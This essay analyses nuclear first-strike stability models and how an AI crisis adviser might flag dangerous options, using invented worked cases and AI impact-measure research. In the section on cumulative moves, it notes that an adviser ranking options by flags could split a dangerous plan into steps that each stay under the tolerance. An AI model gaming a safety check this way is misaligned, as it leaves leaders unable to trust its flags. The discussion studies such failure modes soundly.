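Canavan's costs have two parts. The first is damage to one's own country. The second is the damage one wanted to do to the enemy and failed to do, multiplied by a weight, L, that stands for how much a government cares about hurting its enemy compared with protecting itself. Suppose that the two sides have identical forces. Let A be the number of warheads that the first striker aims at targets other than missiles, such as airfields and ports, and let R be the number of warheads that come back in retaliation. With a thousand such targets on each side, the costs are

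C1 = (1 − e^(−R/1000) + L × e^(−A/1000)) / (1 + L)

C2 = (1 − e^(−A/1000) + L × e^(−R/1000)) / (1 + L)

The exponentials make each additional warhead count for less than the one before it.

Suppose each side has 500 missiles in silos with three warheads each, and 250 missiles on submarines with two each, for a total of 2,000 warheads. A warhead aimed at a silo has an 80 percent chance of destroying the missile inside, no one can find the submarines, and L is 0.6. The attacker does best by sending about 800 warheads at the silos, or 1.6 per silo on average, and the other 1,200 at ports, airfields and similar targets. By Canavan's formula, 0.2^1.6 of the victim's silo missiles survive, or about 8 percent, carrying about 114 warheads. With the 500 warheads on its submarines, the victim can retaliate with about 614.

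If each side keeps the same 2,000 warheads but moves most of them to sea, with one warhead on each of the 500 silo missiles and two on each of 750 submarine missiles, the best attack sends one warhead at each silo. The attacker uses 500 warheads to destroy 400, and the other side retaliates with the remaining 1,600.

| | Aimed at other targets (A) | Retaliation (R) | C1 | C2 | One side's index | Composite |
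|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most warheads in silos | 1,200 | 614 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Most warheads at sea | 1,500 | 1,600 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 1.04 | 1.08 |

In the first case, each side does better to strike first if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 62 percent. In the second, each side does better to wait even if an attack is certain. The second war is also far more destructive for whoever starts it, which is part of why neither side is tempted to strike first.

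In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) calculated that existing American and Soviet forces created no undue instability. They warned that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, since the types of weapons and how each side based them mattered more than the totals. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) extended the method to missile shields and found that a nationwide shield on either side would generally reduce stability.

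Chrzanowski thought the detailed results mattered less than the general lesson that forces should be able to survive an attack, which he called self-evident. He considered these studies more useful for showing which assumptions mattered than for assessing particular forces. A flag that depended on a change in the second decimal place of an index would rely on the detailed results he trusted least.

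### What a live system would have to guess

The example above ran smoothly because every number in it was given. Changing one of them shows how much this hides.

Kent set the cost of peace at zero, but Canavan makes it positive because a hostile government that stays at peace has done none of the damage it wanted to do. In his formula, this cost is L / (1 + L), or 0.375 when L is 0.6, just below the 0.40 cost of striking first in the first case. The strike threshold becomes (0.40 − 0.375) / (0.64 − 0.375), so it falls from 62 percent to about 9 percent even though the adversary's weapons and index are unchanged.

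If L is 0.3 instead, meaning that the adversary cares half as much about hurting its enemy, the attacker's best plan shifts to two warheads per silo. The index rises only from 0.62 to 0.67, but the threshold that includes the cost of peace rises from about 9 percent to about 48 percent. The index is therefore almost the same for an adversary that would strike on a slight suspicion of attack as for one that would strike only if it thought an attack nearly as likely as not. Canavan acknowledges that L is difficult to measure and that nobody can observe it directly.

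Warning systems matter just as much. The first case assumed that the victim's silo missiles stay in the ground until the attack lands. If the victim's radars give it time to launch them all, and the attacker still aims 800 warheads at the empty silos, the victim's cost of going second falls from 0.64 to 0.49 and its index rises from 0.62 to 0.82. Destroying the radars brings the index back to 0.62. An analyst who assumed that missiles always ride out an attack would compute 0.62 both before and after the radar strike and see no reason to flag it. Chrzanowski lists prompt launch among the assumptions that every such study requires, along with how much of each force is on alert and how much damage retaliation must do to deter an attack.

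To compute the index during a crisis, an AI system would need all of the following, and it would need the adversary's own estimates, because the adversary will act on those.

| Input | Why the system would have to guess |
|---|---|
| How many weapons each side has and where they are | Inspections have ended, and submarines and mobile launchers move |
| The chance that a warhead destroys a silo | Nobody has ever attacked a silo in a war |
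| How many bombers, submarines and crews are on alert | The answer changes by the hour in a crisis |
| Whether the adversary would launch on warning | It depends on secret orders and on one leader's nerve |
| How an attacker would divide its warheads among targets | War plans are secret |
| Which losses the adversary's leaders would mind most | They may not know themselves |
| How much they want to hurt their enemy (L) | Nobody can observe it |
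| How bad continued peace looks to them | It depends on how the crisis is going |
| The probability they assign to being attacked | They have reasons to hide it |

Secret knowledge can greatly change the results of a force calculation. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, gives the examples of a hidden method for tracking submarines and a newly discovered fusing fault that makes a whole category of weapons unreliable. A government that had just learned of either would see very different odds from those in even a newly finished study.

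Canavan adds a game in which chance decides which side gets the opportunity to strike first. For the forces in the first case, a first strike would cost no more than peace if each side put 3.5 warheads on each silo missile. The side with the opportunity would then strike, mainly because it knows its opponent would strike if the opportunity passed to it. By striking, it gains almost nothing over peace but avoids the much larger cost of going second. Neither side can measure the other's costs exactly, so each may misjudge when the other becomes dangerous.

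In this game, uncertainty about who will be able to go first restrains both sides. Even with five warheads on each missile, neither side expects to gain by entering the contest while its own chance of being able to go first is below 88 percent. An option that settled who could go first would remove that restraint, even if it destroyed no weapons.

The game is harder with three powers. Canavan finds that a strong state can mount a large first strike on a weak one with a small part of its forces, while the weak state could do little in response even with all of its forces. The strong state is then tempted to strike and the weak state to preempt. These temptations restrain each other when the weak state's forces are medium-sized, but not when they are very small. An adviser that modeled only the two states in a crisis would miss how a move affected a third.

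Chrzanowski also worried that shrinking arsenals could create a new kind of first-strike incentive, a concern that has become more relevant since. Governments can make up for lost weapons with better intelligence, faster data processing and quicker retargeting. If the remaining weapons depend on a few facilities for these functions, an enemy can cripple the force by destroying those facilities. The computers behind a decision-support system could be among them.

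### Nine invented ways to start a war

Davis had used similar exchange calculations for years and thought them good for comparing weapons programs and arms control proposals. But he disagreed with people who believed the calculations revealed much about how a leader would behave in a crisis. He argued that force vulnerability usually gets "too much relative prominence" in discussions of stability, and that desperation and fatalism get too little.

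He began by inventing stories that ended in a first strike, taking ideas from history, fiction, strategic theory, war games and conversations with people who planned nuclear operations. He then reviewed research on how people make bad decisions, to see whether real people make the errors in his stories. Finally, he sorted the causes into a model of a decision.

In the first of the nine stories, a leader who has always thought a nuclear attack suicidal becomes convinced that the enemy is about to strike, and decides that a first strike is his country's only chance, however small. In another, a submarine commander hears that his homeland is under attack and then loses communications. Enemy submarines are trailing him, so he fires without authority. The attack on his homeland was a small demonstration, and the communications failure was an accident. In a third, a demonstration strike kills enough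 people that an outraged leader orders a full-scale attack with almost no discussion. In a fourth, a leader expects to be attacked and fears that his communications will fail before he can order a retaliation, so he strikes first to make sure that his enemy dies too.

Davis counted any large nuclear attack on an opponent's homeland as a first strike, not only attacks meant to disarm. His definition includes attacks made in rage or by mistake, so some of his stories are hard to fit into any calculation of advantage. The balance of forces itself gives the leader a good reason to attack in only a few of the stories. In one, both sides have space-based defenses that are effective but easy to destroy, so whoever shoots first gains a great deal.

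Research on reasoning named several kinds of error. People ignore unlikely events altogether, even catastrophic ones. They make a hard choice easier by exaggerating the strengths of one option and the weaknesses of the others. They see an opponent as purely malicious, and they interpret new information to fit what they already believe. Davis found fatalism in the records of Japan's leaders in 1941, who went to war with countries they knew to be stronger. In a planning document, they conceded that it was nearly impossible to expect an American surrender.

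This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish how much weight force vulnerability deserves. Davis wrote the stories himself, and he says some of them began from concerns he already had, so it isn't surprising that desperation appears in many of them. He chose the historical cases because they show bad reasoning. He also conceded that the facts about forces affect a leader's intuition even if the leader never sees a calculation, and that governments should remove vulnerable forces because people in a crisis reason badly. His disagreement with Kent's group is therefore smaller than it first appears. Both wanted forces that could survive an attack, but Davis thought survivable forces would not be enough.

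### The fault tree and the dangerous ideas

Engineers use a fault tree to trace an accident back through the failures that could have caused it. Davis treated a first strike as the accident and put a leader's thoughts where an engineer would put a broken valve. Just below the decision to strike are conclusions that could each lead to it:

- We should preempt.
- Going first is our only chance of surviving, however small.
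- Going first would give us the upper hand, or deny it to them.
- We can be sure of destroying the enemy only if we go first.
- The final escalation has begun, so we should strike while we can.

Each conclusion in a leader's reasoning has its own causes. To decide to preempt, a leader has to believe that the enemy is very likely to strike first and that striking second would be much worse than striking first. The second belief may come from a hope that an early attack would save something of the country. Removing any of these causes stops that line of reasoning, though the leader may still reach the same decision through another.

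Davis reduced the tree to three dangerous ideas. The first is that total war is inevitable and imminent. A leader may believe this because he has lost control of some of his forces, thinks the enemy has lost control of theirs, or assumes that any use of nuclear weapons must end in a full-scale exchange. The second is that the enemy is almost certain to strike first, perhaps because its doctrine requires it or because it expects to be attacked. The third is that striking second is far worse than striking first, whether because it saves fewer lives, gives less power to force an end to the war, or makes revenge less certain.

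These ideas correspond closely to the parts of the strike threshold. The first lowers W, the value of peace, because a leader who thinks war is coming anyway no longer believes he could keep the peace by waiting. The second is a high estimate of q. The third is a large value for B − S, the amount a state saves by not being caught waiting. Near the end of his report, Davis states the choice in almost the same terms as Schelling. He thought that, with the forces of 1989, going first could make sense only for a leader who was absolutely certain of an attack, and he wanted the standard for certainty to be extremely high.

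An analyst can test the third idea by calculation and check it against the facts. Davis accepted that the dangerous ideas are sometimes true. If one side's missiles are exposed, going second is much worse than going first, and no one can honestly reassure the leader. The first two ideas are beliefs about another government's intentions, which a count of missiles doesn't settle.

### Two leaders, one set of facts

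To show how the same facts could lead to different decisions, Davis wrote tables of rules that a computer could run. RAND already had large simulations of this sort, with several versions of an American leader called Sam and a Soviet leader called Ivan. One version of Sam took about 15,000 lines of code, and each run produced a log of how the model had reached its decision.

In the tables, a leader rates each consideration from very low to very high. Suppose that striking first would do almost nothing for national survival and that an enemy attack seems very likely. A mainstream leader also rates how much waiting would weaken his retaliation. Even if he rates this very high, he does not strike, but readies his missiles to launch once an attack is under way. A leader who thinks mainly about destroying enemy weapons instead rates the military advantage of striking first, and strikes if it is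 high.

Leaders also combine estimates differently. Suppose the staff's worst case for an option is very bad, the expected case is bad and the best case is very good. Davis's conservative leader rates the option very bad, and his optimistic leader rates it mixed. The same person can switch between these approaches. A calm mainstream leader thinks the nation cannot survive a nuclear war, so he pays little attention to whether a first strike might improve its chances. Once he is desperate, survival becomes his main concern and he gives significant weight to the best case.

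Davis's model adds most to the exchange calculation when an adversary is desperate. Kent's ratio assumes that a leader compares the expected outcomes of striking first and waiting. A desperate adversary may instead judge a first strike by its best case and waiting by its worst, which gives it a lower threshold for striking than the ratio implies. It may also have become desperate within the last few hours, without any change in the forces.

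Nobody can test these rules against real decisions to launch a nuclear first strike, because there have been none of the kind Davis describes. He admitted that such models "cannot be empirically validated", and that the uncertainty about how leaders reason is fundamental and more research would not remove it. He would not call them expert systems, the term then used for rule-based programs, because the subject has no experts. He thought they were useful for laying out the issues, the possible lines of reasoning and their consequences so that people could argue about them. His best evidence was that participants in repeated RAND seminars on launching under attack produced very similar tables. They could agree on which variables mattered even when they disagreed about what to do. The tables therefore reflect how American analysts thought about the problem, and a Soviet leader might have thought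 about it differently.

### Displays and checklists

Davis reasoned that a staff can prepare for dangerous ideas if an analyst can predict them. He proposed information displays to counter these ideas as they arose, and checklists of questions for leaders to discuss before a final decision.

Davis's examples show how the same results can encourage or discourage an attack depending on how the staff presents them. The first chart, of a kind that military planners used, shows the percentage of enemy targets that an attack would destroy if the leader went first and if he went second, compared with the planners' goals. For one class of targets, the gap is 40 percentage points, and going second looks much worse. The second chart adds the leader's own view of how much damage is enough. For economic targets and conventional forces, an attack would do enough damage whether he went first or second,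 so the difference no longer matters. The third chart shows casualties at home. Going first lowers them, but even the best case is far above what the leader would regard as limiting the damage. Another version shows the range of uncertainty around each estimate. The figures are illustrative, and Davis did not compute them from real forces.

This proposal is a forerunner of a machine flag. It identifies in advance the kind of reasoning that leads to a first strike and warns the person deciding, who can ignore the warning. But Davis concluded that models like his could not tell a leader what to do in a crisis. Staff could use them to prepare briefings, and a list of the important variables might serve as a checklist, but he wanted leaders to decide by talking to each other in person. He thought decision aids were usually a distraction in such meetings and noted that many had failed. Technical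 people had often designed them without understanding what policymakers cared about.

He put more faith in preparation. The defense secretary or the national security adviser would think the issues through beforehand, discuss them privately with the president and test the results in one or two war games. He also wanted American officials to talk regularly with their Soviet counterparts and encourage them to do the same, since a Soviet leader could hold the same dangerous ideas. A leader who first saw a warning on a screen during a crisis would not have had this preparation.

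His displays also differ from the first-strike test because they were meant to stop a leader from talking himself into an attack, while the test is concerned with the adversary's leader. The same list of ideas can serve both purposes, but applying it to the adversary's leader is harder because the staff can question its own president but has to guess what the other leader is thinking.

### What each would flag

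The table below applies the two methods to some options a crisis adviser might propose. Neither Kent's group nor Davis scored options this way, so the verdicts are inferences from how the methods work.

| Option | Exchange calculation | Davis's dangerous ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Closely trail the adversary's missile submarines | Flag, because warheads that were safe no longer are | Flag if the adversary notices |
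| Fire one nuclear warhead at an empty part of its homeland | No flag, because its forces are intact | Flag, because its leaders may conclude that total war has begun |
| Jam the links between its leaders and their forces | Flag only if the analyst included command links | Flag, because it may fear that it will soon be unable to retaliate |
| Issue a public ultimatum with a deadline | No flag | Flag, because it may conclude that war is inevitable |
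| Slightly improve the accuracy of missiles already aimed at its silos | Small flag | Probably no flag, because a political leader would hardly notice |

The exchange calculation misses any move that changes what the adversary believes without changing its forces. The demonstration shot is the most serious omission because it appears in several of Davis's stories and could be the most dangerous move on the list. The calculation is better at catching slow technical changes that no leader has yet considered but that a staff officer may raise at the worst point in the crisis.

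Davis's list has the opposite problem. In a severe crisis, almost any forceful act could convince a frightened leader that war is inevitable, so the list would flag most of the available options, including some that are no more alarming than doing nothing. The list itself has no scale. Davis's ratings run from very low to very high, but analysts assign them by judgment alone.

An adviser could use the calculation to estimate how much an option increases the disadvantage of striking second, and the list to consider what else the adversary might conclude from that option. Both would still depend on a guess about one particular leader's state of mind, and the calculation's false precision could easily hide the list's vagueness.

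Davis's checklist also covers advice to launch a first strike, which the first-strike test handles badly. After such an attack the adversary can only retaliate, so the test, read literally, would not flag the advice. The checklist applies directly, because the leader would use it to examine whether war is really inevitable, whether the enemy is really about to attack, and whether waiting would really be so much worse.

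## A worked case: three options scored by the test

An analyst can score Davis's dangerous ideas by expressing each guess about the adversary as a number and entering the numbers into the strike-threshold formula. The case below does this for a border crisis like the one with the brigade and the two radars, with a third option added. All the numbers are invented to show how the procedure works and how easily its results change, and they are not estimates for any real country.

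### Scoring the options

The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the adversary's four payoffs before the home side acts, and compute its strike threshold, q*.
2. Estimate the chance the adversary gives to an attack, and subtract it from the threshold. The result is the margin, which is how much more fear the adversary could take before striking looked better than waiting.
3. For each option, estimate the payoffs and the chance again as the adversary would see them afterwards, and recompute the margin.
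4. Flag the option if it makes the margin smaller.

Suppose the adversary values continued peace at W = 0, striking while the home side waits at F = −60, both sides striking simultaneously at B = −80, and waiting while the home side strikes at S = −100. Its threshold is 60 / (60 + 20) = 0.75. After a tense but quiet week, the adversary puts the chance of an attack by the home side at 0.05, so the margin is 0.70.

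Option 1, the large attack on the border brigade, leaves the adversary's nuclear forces as safe as before, so the payoffs stay the same. But the adversary's leaders have learned that the home side is willing to fight, so they raise their estimate to 0.10.

Option 2, the strike on the two warning radars, makes waiting more dangerous for the adversary, so S falls to −120 and the threshold to 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.60. The strike also alarms the adversary's leaders, who raise their estimate to 0.40.

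Option 3 is to move the home side's bombers from two large bases to a dozen smaller airfields. A first strike would now destroy fewer of them and bring heavier retaliation, so F falls to −90 and the threshold rises to 90 / (90 + 20), or about 0.82. But a country might also disperse its bombers just before it attacked, so the adversary's estimate rises to 0.15. One rule in Davis's computer models had the American side raise its warning level to high if Soviet strategic forces dispersed.

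| | Threshold q* | Chance of attack, as the adversary sees it | Margin | Expected gain from striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any option | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 | −56 |
| Option 1: attack the brigade | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 | −52 |
| Option 2: strike the radars | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −20 |
| Option 3: disperse the bombers | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.67 | −73.5 |

The adversary still does better by waiting in every row, but one more alarm could change that after the radar strike. It would take several more after either of the other two options.

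The size test flags the brigade attack and passes the other two. The first-strike test gives its strongest warning about the radar strike, which might kill a few dozen people. The radar strike reduces the margin by 0.50, of which 0.15 comes from the lower threshold and 0.35 from the adversary's greater fear. An analyst could support the smaller part with facts about radars and missiles, but the larger part is a guess about how a few people would interpret the attack.

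The dispersal protects the home side's bombers and reduces what the adversary could gain by striking, but it still leaves the adversary slightly closer to its threshold. Players had a similar worry in the games that the Washington think tank CSIS ran in 2023 for *Algorithmic Stability*. They wanted to send more surveillance equipment to the region for early warning, but recognised that the rival's automated warning systems might not distinguish this from deliberate escalation.

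### Two ways to measure the incentive

In the last two columns of the table, the dispersal is a little dangerous by the margin but the best option on the list by the expected gain. Glasser observed in *Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990* that analysts can identify more than one type of first-strike incentive. This matters here because the choice of measure changes how the dispersal is rated.

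The expected gain from striking equals −margin × [(W − F) + (B − S)]. Both measures therefore reach zero at the same point, where the adversary is indifferent between striking and waiting. Away from that point, a change can improve one measure while worsening the other. After the dispersal, a mistaken first strike would hurt the adversary much more than before, which lowers the expected gain from striking. But the adversary is also more afraid, and the margin to its threshold has shrunk by 0.03.

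The first-strike incentive is defined as the expected gain, so an analyst who applied the definition strictly would not flag the dispersal. But the margin shows how much further alarm the adversary could absorb, which is useful in a crisis because more alarms are likely. The margin also doesn't depend on the units of the payoffs, whereas doubling all four payoffs would double the expected gain. The rest of this case uses the margin.

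### How much is too much

All three options reduce the margin, bringing the adversary closer to striking. Read literally, the test therefore flags all of them, so the rule needs a tolerance, which is a fall in the margin small enough to ignore. With a tolerance of 0.10, the test flags only the radar strike.

Researchers who study harm from AI agents face a more general version of this problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, treat an agent as harmful if it leaves people with less value than they would get if nobody deployed it. Because a robot that knocks over a vase also does harm in this sense, they identify catastrophes by measuring how far the result falls from that baseline towards a second, usually much worse reference point, which is roughly the value of a world that has never been adapted to human preferences.

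In the crisis, the natural second reference point is a margin of zero. The brigade attack uses up about 7 percent of the distance to zero, the radar strike 71 percent and the dispersal 5 percent. This measure works better than a fixed tolerance when the margin is already small. If the margin is down to 0.12, an option that reduces it by another 0.08 passes a fixed tolerance of 0.10, although it uses up two-thirds of what is left.

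The formula doesn't determine where to set the tolerance. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the same difficulty with software agents that lose points for changing their surroundings. Where the surroundings react strongly to ordinary actions, a heavy penalty stops the agent from doing anything, and a light one allows real damage. In a severe crisis, even routine moves such as cancelling leave can alarm the other side, so a strict tolerance would flag nearly everything and a loose one might miss the radar strike. Setting the tolerance means deciding how much risk of nuclear war to accept for a military gain, which is a political decision that someone should make before the crisis.

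### Compared with what

So far the starting margin of 0.70 has stood for doing nothing, which assumes that nothing changes while the home side waits. But waiting can frighten an adversary too. Suppose it expects a response to the border dispute and takes a day of silence as preparation for something worse. Its estimate rises to 0.12 and the margin falls to 0.63. The brigade attack, at 0.65, and the dispersal, at 0.67, now both leave the adversary further from striking than doing nothing would. Even with zero tolerance, the test flags only the radar strike.

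Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction is not always a safe baseline, since an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. Researchers have tried several baselines, and each would cause problems in a crisis.

One baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls the starting state baseline. It penalizes the agent for changes that other people made. In the crisis, if a mistake by the adversary's own intelligence service alarmed the adversary on Monday, every American, Chinese or Russian option would look bad on Tuesday, even a harmless one.

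Another standard is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that this standard gives an agent that has already done something drastic a reason to reverse it as far as it can, whatever harm that causes. Suppose the home side disperses its bombers and an adviser then recommends bringing them back to restore the original position. F returns to −60 and the threshold to 0.75, but the adversary may not lose its fear so quickly. If its estimate stays at 0.15, the margin is 0.60, which is worse than leaving the bombers where they are.

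The third standard compares each action with doing nothing from the present situation onward. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses it partly because it never penalizes the agent for doing nothing. But *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warns that the standard may bias an agent towards inaction when safety requires it to act. Under this standard, a president who did nothing while the adversary's fear rose from 0.05 to 0.60 would never see a flag.

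The simplest remedy is to score doing nothing like any other option, with its own estimate of what the adversary will think tomorrow, and to show the margin at the start of the crisis beside that score. The commander can then see what each option would add and how much of the original margin is already gone.

### Changing one guess

The flags above depend on guesses, so the table varies the guesses one at a time. The starting margin stays at 0.70 and the tolerance at 0.10.

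| Option | Guess changed | New margin | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the brigade | Chance rises to 0.20 instead of 0.10 | 0.55 | Now flagged |
| Strike the radars | Chance stays at 0.05 | 0.55 | Still flagged |
| Strike the radars | S stays at −100 | 0.35 | Still flagged |
| Strike the radars | S falls to −160 instead of −120 | 0.03 | Still flagged |
| Disperse the bombers | Chance rises to 0.30 instead of 0.15 | 0.52 | Now flagged |
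| Disperse the bombers | B falls to −85 | 0.71 | Not flagged, even with no tolerance |

The flag on the radar strike is the most robust. It stays if the adversary's leaders believe the attack had nothing to do with their nuclear weapons, or if they are so alarmed that they overlook their own submarines. It disappears only if the analyst is wrong about both the weapons and the fear. The size of the danger is much less certain, because the remaining margin ranges from a comfortable 0.55 to 0.03.

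The brigade attack gets a flag if the adversary's estimate goes above 0.15. Nobody can tell whether a foreign leader's estimate is 0.10 or 0.16, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the attack is safe. Facts about the brigade could help. If it guards mobile missile launchers, for example, the higher estimate is more likely, and S would also fall.

The last row shows a flaw in the example. Option 3 lowered F, the result of striking a side that was waiting, but left B, the result of both sides striking at once, at −80. The adversary would then do worse by catching the home side waiting than by meeting an attack already on its way, which is hard to believe. Dispersing bombers across a dozen airfields makes them safer in either case, so B should fall too. If B fell only five points, to −85, the threshold would be 0.86 and the margin 0.71, and the literal test would no longer flag the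 dispersal. If B fell to −95, the margin would be about 0.80, clearly better than before.

An analyst under time pressure could easily make this mistake, and the table of results would not show it. An automated adviser could repeat it hundreds of times. Someone should check that each set of payoffs describes a possible war before anyone uses the scores.

### Showing what the staff doesn't know

Nobody knows these values exactly, so a range for each option is more honest than a single number. Suppose the staff thinks the radar strike might raise the adversary's estimate to between 0.15 and 0.70 and lower S to between −105 and −140. In the best case the margin is 0.56. In the worst case the threshold is 0.50, the margin is −0.20, and the adversary does better by striking. If the staff thinks the brigade attack might raise the estimate to between 0.06 and 0.30, its margin ranges from 0.69 to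 0.45.

The expected figure of 0.20 for the radar strike does not show that the strike leads to nuclear war under some reasonable guesses, while the brigade attack does so under none. Davis's conservative leader would look at the worst case and his optimist at the best, but if both saw the whole range, they could at least argue about the same estimates. The display should also show which guess matters most, since a commander may know something about it that the staff does not, for example from a recent telephone call with the other leader.

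Developers could have a language model produce the estimate a hundred times and show how much the answers vary. This would measure how consistent the model is, but the adversary's leaders might hold a view that appears in none of the answers.

### Deadlines

A score taken at one moment can miss danger that arrives later. Suppose that instead of attacking, the home side issues an ultimatum that expires in 48 hours. When the adversary receives it, it puts the probability of an attack at only 0.10, because the home side has just promised to wait. In the last hour, that estimate might be 0.50, which would cut the margin from 0.65 to 0.25. An analyst who scored the ultimatum on the day it was issued would not flag it, and that judgment would be wrong by the second evening.

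*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* handles delayed effects by simulating the world with and without the action, with the agent doing nothing further in either case. In the crisis, the analyst would estimate the margin under each option for each of the next several days and flag the lowest estimate. The radar strike scores no better even if the adversary can replace its radars in three weeks, because the margin is probably lowest in the first few hours, when the adversary's leaders know least about why the radars went silent.

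### Moves that add up

Governments in a crisis take several actions at once and keep acting for days. If the test measured each move against the day before, a tolerance of 0.10 would allow seven moves that each reduced the margin by exactly that much, using up the whole 0.70 without a flag. An adviser that ranks options partly by whether they draw flags would also have a reason to split a dangerous plan into steps that each stay within the limit.

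Moves can also reinforce each other. The brigade attack roughly doubles the adversary's estimated odds of an attack, from 1:19 to 1:9. The dispersal multiplies them by about 3.4, and the radar strike by almost 13. If the adversary treats the moves as independent evidence, it should multiply these effects together under Bayes' rule. After both the brigade attack and the dispersal, its estimated probability of an attack is 0.27 and the margin is 0.55. The two moves reduce the margin by 0.05 and 0.03 when scored separately, but by 0.15 together, which exceeds the tolerance.

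With all three moves, the adversary's estimate is 0.83. The threshold is 90 / (90 + 40), or 0.69, so the adversary does better to strike first, though no single move would have been enough. If the adversary instead added the three increases in its estimate, it would reach only 0.55 and would wait. If it saw all three moves as parts of a limited border war, they would count as one piece of evidence instead of three, and its estimate might be even lower. The result depends on how the adversary's intelligence staff combines reports, which the home side is very unlikely to know.

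Combining options can also help. If the home side announces the dispersal in advance and invites observers to the airfields, the adversary's estimate might rise only to 0.08. The margin would then be 0.74, better than before the bombers moved.

Small risks add up if a government takes them often enough, as Davis stressed when he defined first-strike stability over a long period, such as the next hundred years. If a crisis carries a 2 percent risk of a first strike each day, the risk over two weeks is about 25 percent. The margin doesn't include this cumulative risk, because it measures how close the adversary is to striking, not how long it stays that close.

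### A third nuclear power

The case has one adversary, but in a real crisis between any two of the United States, Russia and China, the third would be watching. Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* argues that a system of three great nuclear powers gives states stronger reasons to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, and NDU Press' *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2025) also expects more crisis instability. Both are forecasts made without experience of a crisis between three such powers.

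Each option therefore needs a separate score for each nuclear power. Suppose the onlooker has a small force, mostly in silos, which gives it a threshold of 0.35, and it puts the chance of being attacked at 0.05. When the home side disperses its bombers, the onlooker can't be sure which country the bombers are meant for, so it raises its estimate to 0.20. Its threshold hardly changes, because it never had enough warheads to destroy the bombers on the ground. Its margin halves, from 0.30 to 0.15, and the dispersal fails the test for the onlooker even though it passes for the adversary.

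Adding the scores together can mislead. Best and Bracken (1995), in *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, calculated how missile defences in the United States and Russia would change the incentives of all the major nuclear countries, in every possible coalition, to attack first. With only two powers, small or medium-sized defences usually made a first strike more likely to benefit the attacker. With several powers, the same defences improved stability overall, because the other countries' incentives to strike first fell by more than those of the two builders rose. An adviser that reported only the total would have approved the defences without mentioning that the two countries with the largest arsenals had become more dangerous to each other.

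### What the scores leave out

The test measures how fear of an attack could lead the adversary to strike first, but a government can start a war for other reasons. An economic embargo, for example, gets no flag if the analyst keeps W, the value the adversary places on continued peace, at 0. If the adversary now values continued peace at −40, its threshold is 20 / (20 + 20) = 0.50, and the margin falls to 0.45 if its estimate of an attack stays at 0.05. The analyst will find this preventive motive only by asking how the adversary values continued peace.

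In one of Davis's stories, a leader launches a nuclear attack in a rage for revenge, without calculating any advantage. His invasion has failed, his allies are deserting him and he fears that his rivals will overthrow him. Of the three options, the attack on the brigade is the most likely to put a leader in this position because it would inflict a public military defeat. The first-strike test passes this option, but the size test flags it.

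The score also does not count the people an option would kill, unless their deaths change what the adversary expects. Suppose the adviser proposes to bomb the power and water plants of a large city in winter. The strikes would leave the adversary's nuclear forces untouched and raise its estimated probability of a nuclear attack only to 0.08. They could kill thousands of civilians and be a war crime, yet their margin is 0.67, the same as for moving the bombers to other airfields, which would hurt nobody.

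## The strategic argument: options that raise the danger but may deter

The scores also leave out the wars an option might prevent. A government sometimes frightens an adversary on purpose, because fear of a larger war may keep the adversary out of an ally's territory. The first-strike test would flag many of the moves that create this fear. Strategists argued for such moves long before anyone proposed the test, and some of them also helped develop the idea of crisis stability.

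### A risk that neither side controls

Schelling's model of mutual fear underlies the test, but he also supplied the best argument against it, in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* on threats that leave something to chance. If a government threatens to answer the invasion of an ally with all-out nuclear war, the invader may not believe it, because carrying out the threat would destroy the government too. Saying only that it might respond doesn't help, because the government would still be free to choose when the time comes, and the invader can guess that it will choose not to.

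Schelling's solution was a threat whose outcome the threatener does not fully control. When two nuclear powers fight a small war or put their forces on alert, a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread order can turn the crisis into a general war that neither wants. An invader must consider this risk even if it is sure that the other government would never choose general war. Schelling described American troops in Europe as a series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of general war would rise as Soviet forces moved from one to the next.

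Suppose an adversary would gain 4 by taking an island from the home side's ally, and each side would lose 100 in an all-out war. If the home side stations troops on the island, an invasion would carry a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. The adversary's expected loss from invading would then be 5, more than the 4 it would gain, so it stays away. The home side can credibly run this risk if the island is worth more than 5 to it.

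A government can't create this risk just by announcing it. Schelling joked about a government telling its enemy that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. The government has to do things that make everyone less sure the conflict will stay limited, such as committing more troops, bringing in new weapons or adopting a menacing strategic posture. Schelling thought the 1958 landing of American troops in Lebanon succeeded precisely because it was risky, and because the Communist side could raise or lower the risk by its response.

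If the adversary has already taken the island, the home side may have to create a danger and maintain it until the adversary leaves. Schelling compared this to rocking a boat that both sides are sitting in. A 1 percent risk of disaster each week adds up to about 4 percent over a month and 23 percent over six months, so the tactic makes sense only if the adversary can comply quickly.

An adviser using the first-strike test would flag most of these moves, because each makes the adversary think an attack is more likely. If leaders always rejected the flagged moves, an adversary could count on them to back away from any dangerous confrontation, and the island would be easier to take.

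### Frightening an adversary without exposing its weapons

The main reply is that deterrence and first-strike incentives depend on different comparisons. The invader is deterred because any war would be much worse than peace. It is tempted to strike first when being caught waiting would be much worse than striking, a gap given by the difference between B and S in the strike threshold. A move can therefore make war seem closer without making it more attractive to start.

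In the worked case, the adversary's threshold was 0.75 and it put the probability of an attack at 0.05. Suppose that stationing troops on the island raises that estimate to 0.25 but leaves the adversary's weapons as safe as before. The margin falls from 0.70 to 0.50. If most of the adversary's warheads were at sea and its threshold were 0.95, the margin after the deployment would be 0.70. A government that wants to use risk as a threat can do so more safely against an adversary whose weapons are secure.

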